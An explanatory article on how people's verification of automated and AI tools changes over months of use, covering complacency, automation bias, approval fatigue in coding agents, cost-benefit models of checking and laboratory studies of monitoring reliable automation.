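# How Months of Regular Use Change the Way People Check Automated Systems

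## What checking is and how it is measured

Checking, or verification, means comparing a system's output with independent information before relying on it. A driver checks by glancing at a road sign after the satellite navigation announces a turn, and an accountant by adding up a column that a spreadsheet has already totalled. Researchers have argued since at least the early 1980s that automation can make the human supervisor's job harder. Daily use of AI has made this problem common. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day. For most of them, how they treat a tool after months of use, when they know it well and it has usually been right, matters more than how they treat it when it is new.

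A programmer who starts using a coding agent, an AI program that writes, edits and runs code on request, might read every line it produces in the first week. By the sixth month, she might scroll through the changes, see that the automatic tests pass, and move on. Some specialists at AI companies describe their own work similarly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Several different changes would fit this description of the programmer. She may open fewer pieces of code, or open them all and read less of each. She may trust the agent more, or have lost some of her ability to judge its work. She may also be behaving sensibly, because the agent now makes fewer mistakes.

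### Rate, depth and detection

The checking rate is the share of outputs that a person checks at all. Checking depth is how much of the information needed to verify an output the person looks at. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person recognises as wrong when reviewing them.

| | Checking rate | Checking depth | Detection rate | Errors she catches | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
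| At the start | 100% | 100% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Sixth month, if she opens fewer pieces | 25% | 100% | 80% | 4 | 16 |
| Sixth month, if she skims every piece | 100% | 25% | 20% | 4 | 16 |

The number of errors she catches is the number of wrong outputs times the checking rate times the detection rate, so if she opens a quarter of the pieces, she catches 20 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 4. Depth is not a separate term because it affects the detection rate. Someone who reads a quarter of the relevant code will recognise fewer of the faults in it. In this example, opening fewer pieces and skimming more reduce the number of errors caught by the same amount, but a manager who counted only the pieces she opened would notice only the first change. The formula also assumes that the pieces she opens are no more likely to be wrong than the ones she skips. This may not hold for discretionary checks, which she chooses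 whether to make. If she is good at judging which pieces are likely to be wrong, the quarter she opens may contain most of the errors.

Experimenters can measure depth directly by hiding the evidence until someone asks for it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Most of them worked with an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the experimenters could log the share of necessary readings each student opened before ordering a repair. Late in the experiment, the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although 11 of those 18 had checked to full depth, opening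 every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who missed the mistake had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed it.

A seeded error is a known error that researchers place among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. Detection is hard to measure without seeded errors, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors reviewers missed.

### Trust and skill

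Trust is an attitude towards the tool, and researchers often measure it by asking users about it. In *Tailored to you*, for example, participants perceived a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions. This change of opinion may or may not lead people to check less. A programmer may skim her agent's code late on a Friday even though she distrusts it, or read every line because her employer insists, even though she trusts it completely.

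Skill is the ability to find an error when one tries. The 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis probably had it. Manzey and colleagues had given everyone the same basic training and assigned them to groups at random, and 13 of the 14 students who faced the same fault without an aid identified it correctly.

Skill can also rise with experience. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge whether sentences from an AI model's answers were factually accurate. Without AI help, the workers judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. These figures include correct sentences that workers passed, so they are not quite detection rates. They also don't measure how many sentences the same people would look up if nobody paid them to, and someone could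 easily become better at checking while doing less of it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking less than the system's reliability and the consequences of an error warrant. Reliability is the share of the system's outputs that are correct for a given kind of task. Whether a fall in checking is complacency therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong, how serious a missed error is and how much effort a check takes. In the life-support experiment, the students opened fewer readings in later blocks, but this decline showed little complacency because the readings they dropped were useful rather than essential, and they still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones.

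Automation bias means giving a system's advice more weight than the available evidence justifies. The two ideas overlap. Manzey and colleagues describe three ways a person can end up following bad advice: not gathering all the evidence, gathering it but discounting it, or looking at it without taking it in. Following wrong advice is a commission error. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. The programmer makes an omission error if she ships code with a security hole because her scanner raised no alert about it.

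### Accepting advice and ignoring warnings

People use "fatigue" and "complacency" for two behaviours that tend to have opposite causes. People who accept advice unchecked have often learned that the tool is nearly always right, while those who ignore warnings have often learned that the warnings are nearly always wrong.

Experience can teach people, quite accurately, that most of a system's alerts are false. Imagine an alarm that catches 90% of real problems but also goes off in 10% of harmless cases, where one case in a hundred is a real problem. Out of 1,000 cases, it will flag 9 of the 10 real problems and 99 of the 990 harmless cases, so only 9 of its 108 alerts, about 8%, are real problems. To override an alert or recommendation is to dismiss it, rightly or wrongly. A person who overrides most of these alerts is mostly right to do so, and a high override rate is not evidence of carelessness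 unless someone has checked which alerts the person dismissed. Ignoring warnings and accepting advice unchecked also need different remedies. Fewer false alarms should help with the first, but making a tool's advice more reliable gives people even more reason to accept it unchecked.

Permission prompts in coding agents combine the two behaviours, because a user who clicks "approve" without reading both dismisses a warning and accepts an AI's proposal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

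According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure doesn't measure how often users check the commands. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is better evidence about checking, but plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do.

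### Scalable oversight and spot checks

Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI that produces too much work, or work too difficult, for people to judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and in 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output passes expert understanding. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the problem of difficulty, to distinguish it from the problem of volume. Many of the proposed methods use AI to help people judge AI. For example, one model criticises another's answer, or two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. But people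 still have to audit samples of a system's output, label examples from which models learn, and test automated graders, which are AI models that score other models' output.

Much of this work consists of spot checks, in which people review a sample of outputs chosen by a rule rather than by the reviewer's mood or suspicion. For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), researchers judged by hand a random 20% (272) of the results their automated graders had scored, and agreed with the graders on 96%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had three people rate each output in a random 5% sample (198 outputs). Their ratings matched the automated grader's much less closely, with a rank correlation (where 1 would be perfect agreement) of 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was. The human raters agreed with one another even less. If the people doing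 a spot check miss most errors, the system will seem to make fewer errors than it does.

### How researchers observe change over time

Single-session experiments give the clearest evidence about causes because experimenters can seed errors, assign people to groups at random and log every click. But they are too short to observe a habit. The life-support students trained on one day and worked through five 40-minute blocks on the next, and a decline over an afternoon may be temporary tiredness. Participants also know they are being studied.

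Studies that follow the same people for months are the most direct way to see how checking changes with use, but participants drop out, and the studies often measure something related to checking instead of checking itself. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. They had 21 respondents, then 36, then 23, because some people dropped out and others joined. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, but the groups were small and their members changed, so some of that rise may come from who happened to answer. The survey also asked people whether they could prove a solution correct, which measures their confidence, but it did not record whether they tried.

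The direction of a trend can depend on the starting point. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked conversations over a month and found that participants' agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Their questioning of it rose from 12.8% at the start to 17.7% in week 2, then fell to 15.6% in week 4. A caption in the paper describes the questioning as declining, which is true only when measured from week 2. Neither agreement nor questioning is a checking rate, since people can look things up without telling the chatbot.

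An easier approach is to compare people with different amounts of experience at one moment. In a March economic report, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude, and about 4 points more often after adjustment for the task, the model, the country and the type of use. They may have learned from experience, or they may have been different from the start, as early adopters tend to be. Success rates also don't show how much either group checked Claude's work.

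Researchers can also repeat an old experiment years later, once a novel tool has become ordinary. This shows how a population has changed, not how any one person has, and by then the tool and people's expectations of it will also have changed. Jain and colleagues used a similar design over a shorter interval, running successive waves with workers from the same pool. They did not limit the comparison to the same individuals, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from better workers staying on.

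### What can pass for a decline in checking

The average rate of checking can fall even when no individual checks less, because the users who check most may quit. Suppose five of ten users check 80% of outputs and the other five check 20%, for an average of 50%. If the first five find that checking takes up the time the tool saves and stop using it, the average six months later is 20%, though the remaining users check as much as before. Anthropic acknowledges that its own data leave out people who signed up a year earlier and have since left. The bias can run the other way if careless users leave after errors they missed cause them problems. Comparing each remaining user with their own earlier behaviour removes this bias.

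Improvements in the software are harder to account for, because people may really check less without being complacent. Suppose the programmer's agent improves, so that 4 pieces of code in 200 are wrong instead of 20, and she now opens only a quarter of the pieces but reads those as carefully as before. On average she will catch 0.8 errors a month and miss 3.2, slightly fewer than the 4 she missed when she read everything. Someone who counted only the errors she reported would see a drop from 16 a month to less than one and might conclude that she had stopped paying attention. A study that does not record the tool's reliability at each point cannot rule out better software as the explanation.

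A change in default settings can reduce manual approvals even when users are as attentive as before. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automatic classifier reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. A plot of manual approvals per user that summer should therefore show a sharp drop in mid-August. Users who had already set their own default kept it, so the drop would also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to how carefully they check. By contrast, a user who turns the prompts off herself has chosen to check less.

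## How much checking a reliable system warrants

A programmer who turns off her agent's permission prompts may have become careless, or she may have worked out that they were no longer worth reading. To tell which, we need to know how much a check is worth.

### When a check pays

Suppose that a share e of a tool's outputs are wrong, and that someone who checks a wrong output recognises the error with probability d, the detection rate. An error that slips through costs L minutes more than one she catches at once, and a check takes c minutes. The check prevents that loss only if the output is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability e × d. On average it saves e × d × L minutes, so it pays when

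e × d × L > c

Checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below c / (d × L), where c is the time a check takes, d is the share of errors it catches, and L is the time an uncaught error wastes. If a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour, the threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves an average of 4.8 minutes, more than the 2 minutes it takes. If the tool improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves only about half a minute. A user who cared only about her time would then be right to stop checking altogether.

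If an uncaught error wastes ten hours instead of one, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile drops to about 0.42%, so the tool that is wrong 1% of the time is worth checking every time. A tenfold rise in the stakes cancels a tenfold improvement in reliability. Someone who uses the same chatbot for party invitations and contracts should check the contracts far more, even if it makes mistakes equally often in both.

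People do respond to the effort and benefits of checking, at least over a single session. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to find the exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. In one experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. Making checks easier also helped. When the display changed the colour of the AI's path from the point where it went through a wall, the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. Both results measure how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which is only indirect evidence of how much they checked.

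Survey answers fit the same pattern. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of respondents said they always verify a chatbot's factual content, while 36.6% said they always verify its creative ideas. A wrong fact usually does more harm than a weak idea, and facts are easier to look up. These figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how much people check.

### How long to look

The rule treats every check as the same length, so it recommends checking every output of a given kind or none. In practice people also choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, to work out how long a worker should spend reading an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes k minutes on average. If she plans to read for t minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error and she misses it is e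 × exp(−t/k). If an error remains, she has about a 1/k chance of finding it in one more minute, which would save L. She should stop when another minute of reading would save no more than a minute on average, which happens when the chance of a missed error has fallen to k/L.

This stopping point doesn't depend on the tool's initial error rate. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and catching it saves 590 minutes, so the worker should stop when the chance that an error remains is about 0.85%. She reaches that point after about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, and in less than a minute if 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of her drafts go out with an error. A better tool saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when she can stop checking. Checking time could therefore fall by more than 90% over a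 year of software improvements without any complacency. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and when Lijo tried other curves, the share of uncaught errors drifted as the tool improved.

Overestimating a tool's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In the same example, if the tool is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 minutes less on each draft. But once someone has dealt with the extra errors, the draft has taken 33.5 minutes longer in total than it should have. A worker who thinks the tool is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. Someone unsure of a tool's error rate should therefore lean towards checking too much.

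### Whose loss, and which error rate

A worker often bears only part of the loss her mistakes cause. Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and each uncaught error means an hour of rework for the programmer but a loss of ten hours for her employer. Counting only her own loss, she should stop checking, even though her employer's loss would justify checking everything. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this gap formally in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. The worker in their model can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and leave the result unchecked. In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution.

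In this model, a tiny change in the AI's quality or in the worker's ability to spot errors can make her switch from one way of working to another. She might go from careful review to almost none within a short time, and her supervisor might suspect burnout or bias when she was only following her own incentives. Calling her complacent would amount to objecting that she counts only her own losses.

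It is just as easy to use the wrong value of e. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concerns AI that performs well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. It assumes that users may have seen overall benchmark scores but don't know how reliable the tool is on the task in front of them. A tool that is wrong on 0.5% of routine jobs and 8% of unusual ones has an overall error rate of 2% if a fifth of its jobs are unusual. A user with a threshold of 4.2% going by this average would check nothing, although every unusual job deserves a check.

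The rule also leaves out what people learn from checking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, points out that as agents improve, checks do less to catch errors and more to keep users' trust accurate. A check that takes more time than it saves can still be worthwhile if it would reveal that an update has made the tool worse. Someone also has to establish that the error rate is below the threshold before anyone has good reason to stop checking. In Lijo's example, that would take 352 checked drafts without an error.

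### The need for a standard

In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that to show an operator was complacent, a researcher must first calculate how often an ideal operator would have looked at the instruments, then show that the real one looked less often. A missed fault is not evidence of complacency, because an operator can look at only one instrument at a time. Even if she divides her attention in the best possible way, she will miss some faults that appear on one instrument while she is looking at another. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

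*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if they were growing complacent. In that model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the rule above it depends heavily on reliability. Whether researchers judge people complacent can therefore depend on which model of good monitoring they use.

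Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to the objection in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They agreed that complacency means monitoring below some standard or optimal level, and argued that some experiments had such a standard. In the life-support simulation, for instance, researchers knew exactly which readings a complete check required.

This answers part of the objection by establishing what a complete check is, but it doesn't establish that every diagnosis deserves one. The experimenters settled that by instruction. In *Misuse of automation*, for example, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) warned their students always to cross-check the aid's diagnosis before confirming it. That instruction is a fair standard in a laboratory, and a student who opened fewer readings than a complete check required was disobeying it. Most people who use a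 chatbot at work have no such instruction, so their standard has to come from estimates of e, d, L and c.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance summarises, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, a person who failed to see the risk has misjudged e or L, while one who accepted it may have both right and still decide that the check takes too much effort.

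### How uncaught errors distort learning

Most users have to learn the error rate, e, from experience, and their experience depends on how much they check. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a user catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. If she checks all 1,000, she finds 40 errors. If she checks one in five, she looks at about 10 wrong outputs and finds 8. If she assumes that every output she hasn't flagged is correct, her perceived error rate is e × q × d, where q is the share of outputs she checks and d is the share of errors she catches in them. This is 4% when she checks everything and 0.8% when she checks a fifth, so checking less makes the tool seem five times more reliable even though its actual error rate is the same.

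She can avoid this distortion by counting only the outputs she has checked. Her 8 errors in 200 checks give a rate of 4% again, because q changes the number of errors she finds and the number of outputs she counts in the same proportion. This is still below the true 5% because she misses a fifth of the errors in the outputs she checks, but the rule uses e × d, the number of errors found per check. With an hour at stake, a 4% rate means that each check saves 2.4 minutes on average and takes 2, so she should carry on. If she used the 0.8% figure, she would estimate a saving of about half a minute and stop checking.

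A user can estimate a tool's error rate from only the outputs she checks if those outputs are typical. If she checks only what looks suspicious, her estimate will be too high. Skimming also distorts the estimate. If 5% of outputs contain errors and she reads so quickly that she catches only 20% of the errors, she will find one in every hundred checks and may conclude that the tool is excellent.

People sometimes discover errors later, when code crashes or a customer complains, and this partly corrects their impression of how reliable a system is. When they don't discover the errors, they may learn very little about its reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with AI advisors that were either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after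 each conversation, they followed the accurate advisors 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the bad advisors at least as often as the good ones. The experiments covered only five conversations per person and measured reliance on advice rather than checking, but they suggest that using a tool doesn't by itself teach people how reliable it is.

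### Learned carelessness

Psychologists use the term "learned carelessness" for what can happen when people cut corners and nothing goes wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a similar process with automated aids. Each piece of correct advice raises the user's trust, and she puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, this has no bad consequences, and the time she saves acts as a reward that leads her to check even less. When the aid fails and she notices, however, her trust drops and she checks more.

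The first loop runs every time the tool is right, while the second runs only when the user notices a failure. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a user who checks every output and catches 80% of the errors finds one error per 25 outputs. If she checks only a fifth of the outputs, she finds one per 125. If the tool is also ten times more reliable, she finds one per 1,250. The correction weakens as she checks less, and her distorted sense of the error rate makes this worse.

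The same pattern can appear without an automated tool. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss between a train and a team of track workers close to Bessacarr, in northern England. Earlier that day, the team had walked back from their site without arranging for trains to stop, and had come to no harm. They assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch and acted on that assumption, although one safe walk is almost no evidence about a rare danger.

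Learned carelessness resembles rational adjustment at first, since in both cases people check a tool less as it proves reliable. A rational user stops cutting back when the expected harm from skipping another check would outweigh the effort saved. With learned carelessness, the user keeps cutting back until she notices a failure, and she may be checking too little long before then.

### Habit

A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers with little or no deliberation. A programmer who has clicked "approve" on the same prompt thousands of times may click it before she has decided whether to approve. Habits can also protect people. Respondents in *Verification Without Distrust* often described checking as a standing practice that had little to do with doubting a particular answer, and someone with this habit may keep checking a tool after she has come to trust it.

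Habits take longer to form than most experiments last. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How Are Habits Formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do once a day in response to a regular cue, such as drinking a glass of water with lunch. Over 12 weeks the volunteers rated how automatic it felt. The ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and missing a single day made little difference. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted this curve well, the median time to come within 5% of the plateau was 66 days, with a range from 18 to an estimated 254.

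Those volunteers acted once a day, whereas a user of a coding agent may approve dozens of commands in a morning. Her habit could form within a week or two if repetitions matter more than days, but it could take months if the passage of time matters too.

In *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002), Wendy Wood, Quinn and Kashy had students record what they were doing every hour. About 43% of the actions were things they did almost every day and usually in the same place, often while thinking about something else. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, where the usual cues were missing, they ate less of the stale popcorn. Neither study involved checking a machine, but the popcorn result suggests that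 a user could keep approving an agent's commands in the usual window even after she knew they had become worse.

### Telling the explanations apart

Lapses of attention are a third possible explanation for missed errors. The user opens the output intending to check it, but she is thinking about something else. A good tool rarely makes errors, which makes it hard to stay alert for them. According to Grier (2003), typically only 2% to 5% of events in laboratory vigilance studies are ones the observer has to detect, and the share may be even lower in real work. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for human beings even in principle. Even a well-motivated user will therefore have some lapses.

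Rational adjustment, habit and lapses can all leave a user catching fewer errors after six months than in her first week. These explanations predict different responses from her when something changes.

| What changes | Rational adjustment | Habit | Lapses of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool becomes less reliable, and users know it | They check more outputs, and more deeply | Little changes while the routine stays the same | They open as many outputs as before, and may notice more errors as errors become less rare |
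| An uncaught error becomes more costly | They check more at once | Little changes while the routine stays the same | They try harder, but still miss some errors |
| The tool fails once | Experienced users barely react, and new users react more | They pause briefly, then return to the routine | They may be more alert for a while, with little lasting change |

The test of reliability works only if users know about the change. Suppose a tool's error rate rises from 1% to 5% without any announcement. A user who checks a fifth of the outputs and catches 80% of the errors in them used to find one error in every 625 outputs, and now finds one in every 125. She may take weeks to notice the difference. Until then she will keep checking at the same rate, even if she responds sensibly to everything she sees, so the test can't distinguish her from a habitual user.

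A change in stakes makes a cleaner test because an employer can announce it, so users don't have to discover it by trial and error. The maze experiment with the two bonuses was such a test, and its result supports rational adjustment. But participants had used the simulated AI for only minutes. Testing whether the same holds after months of use would require raising the stakes for people with established routines.

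A single failure should matter little to a rational user with long experience. If she has found 2 errors in 400 checks, a third error on the next check raises her estimate of the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.75%. That is still far below the 4.2% threshold, so she has no reason to change what she does unless the failure suggests that the tool has changed or that errors cost more than she thought. If she instead reads everything for a week and then gradually returns to her old habits, learned carelessness explains her behaviour better than rational calculation does, since the failure frightens her and each later success rewards her for relaxing. Reichenbach and colleagues found that one early failure kept students checking more for the rest of the session.

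Habits and lapses also differ in what interrupts them. *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Witt, 2005) followed students who moved to a new university and found that their old habits tended to survive only where the surroundings stayed similar. A redesigned approval screen should therefore disrupt a habit of clicking through, even if the tool and the stakes are the same. A lapse from tiredness should instead end after a rest. If a programmer catches fewer errors by Friday afternoon but recovers by Monday morning, she was probably tired, because a habit would have lasted through the weekend.

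## Laboratory experiments on reliability and checking

Researchers usually study these effects by seating volunteers at a simulated control panel, letting automation do part of the work and then making it fail. They can set how often the automation is right, which they can't do with a commercial chatbot. Most measure how often volunteers notice the failures, and only a few also record what volunteers looked at.

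### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

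Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. In each, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted. The automation normally caught the malfunction, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, no warning appeared, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the right key. Reliability was the share of malfunctions that the automation caught. It stayed at 87.5% for some participants and at 56.25% for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

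In the first ten minutes, the group whose automation had constant reliability and the group whose automation varied in reliability caught similar shares of the malfunctions that the automation missed. In every later block, the varying group caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the varying group.

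The researchers had expected constancy to matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view grows stronger each time the device behaves in the same way. They were more surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference. When the automation missed seven malfunctions in each block, people caught no greater a proportion of them than when it missed two. However, with 24 participants split between four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

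The instructions also make the result harder to interpret as complacency. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but added that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore still following part of the instructions. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. People missed failures when other work competed for their attention, as it does for most people who use AI at work.

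### Very reliable automation

An aircraft system that missed one malfunction in eight would be unusable, so Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the worse they monitored it, and they did worst when monitoring took more thought. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions, and found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system.

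This decline over repeated sessions is the closest these experiments come to measuring the effect of regular use. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to describe the same two studies and specifies that the continuing decline occurred with highly reliable systems. People who reported trusting automation more, or using it more often, also monitored worse. This doesn't show that trust caused the worse monitoring, because trust rose with the system's reliability, and a more reliable system also gives people less reason to look and less practice at finding failures.

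People who detect a smaller share of failures in a more reliable system may still be using their attention sensibly. To find out, researchers need to know where people looked and how many failures both the person and the machine missed. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey measured both in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. They tracked the eyes of 65 engineering students for 30 minutes in a newer version of the same flight simulation. This time the automation only raised an alarm, and the student had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. Four groups had alarms of different reliability, and a fifth group had none.

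| Share of malfunctions the alarm flagged | Malfunctions left for the student to find, per ten minutes | Share of these the student found | Malfunctions missed, per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 74.9% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 70.5% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 57.7% | 0.8 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51.3% | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and assumes that students dealt with every malfunction the alarm flagged. Students with the best alarm found a smaller share of the malfunctions it missed, but fewer malfunctions went unnoticed in total. The differences in the share found were not statistically significant. With 13 students in each group, the 51.3% represents only 20 of 39 malfunctions.

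The eye-tracking results fit a sensible division of attention. Students with the two most reliable alarms spent the least time looking at the gauges, while students with the least reliable alarm looked at them about as much as students with no alarm. The students with the two most reliable alarms looked less even though they underestimated their alarms' reliability, putting the 87.5% alarm at about 80% and the 93.75% alarm at about 87%.

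People seem to adjust less well when they supervise several systems at once. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants simultaneously monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention fairly evenly between the displays and detected failures about equally well on each. An ideal supervisor would have spent more time on the least reliable display. The participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because they give the supervisor nothing to react to, whereas a false alarm draws attention to the error.

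Changes in reliability are hard to notice too, particularly in a good system. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, 60 people worked with aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. When the aid had started at 90%, people were less likely to report a small loss, and even after longer monitoring, the loss had to be larger before there was a 50% chance that they would report it. Yet anyone who saw every error should find a loss easier to spot in the better aid, because a 5-point drop raises the number of errors by half from a 90% start but only by a fifth from a 75% start. People may have been looking less closely at the better aid, or they may have needed more evidence before they changed their minds about it. The experiment measured reports of failure but not checking,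 so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

People in the flight simulations had to remember to look at the gauges, whereas the students in the Berlin life-support experiments had to decide after each fault whether to confirm the aid's diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues used this set-up to compare the effects of a long run of correct diagnoses with those of one early failure. Their 88 engineering students first learned to diagnose faults unaided and had to pass a test. They then worked with an aid that carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis.

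The experiment had four groups of 22 students. Two groups saw the aid give 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour before it gave a wrong one, and the other two saw it give 20 over two hours. In each pair, one group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The researchers told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

Manzey and colleagues describe this experiment again as the second of two in their 2012 article. The numbers of men and women, the payment, the test statistics and all the error counts are the same in both publications, so the two reports are one piece of evidence.

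Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. When the aid gave its final wrong diagnosis, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 without one (20.4%). Both publications suggest that experiencing failures could protect people from following bad advice, and Manzey and colleagues propose considering it for training.

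The long run of success had no such effect. Among students who had met no early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. In the groups with an early failure, no students followed it after 5 correct diagnoses, and 2 did after 20. Neither difference suggests that people steadily become more careless, and the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect overall. The share of readings that students opened didn't change significantly over the two hours either. But only 11 students made the error in total, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The groups with more correct diagnoses had also worked for longer, so improvements in skill could have hidden an increase in carelessness.

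In this experiment, the students' trust in the aid fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. A researcher who had only asked them about trust would have wrongly concluded that they were checking less as their trust recovered.

Students also checked less completely when a check took more work. In the first Berlin experiment, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. For the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, and they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. Students whose aid did the repairs itself were the most likely to skip these interventions. They never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis, and they seem to have carried the habit of not using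 them over to their checks.

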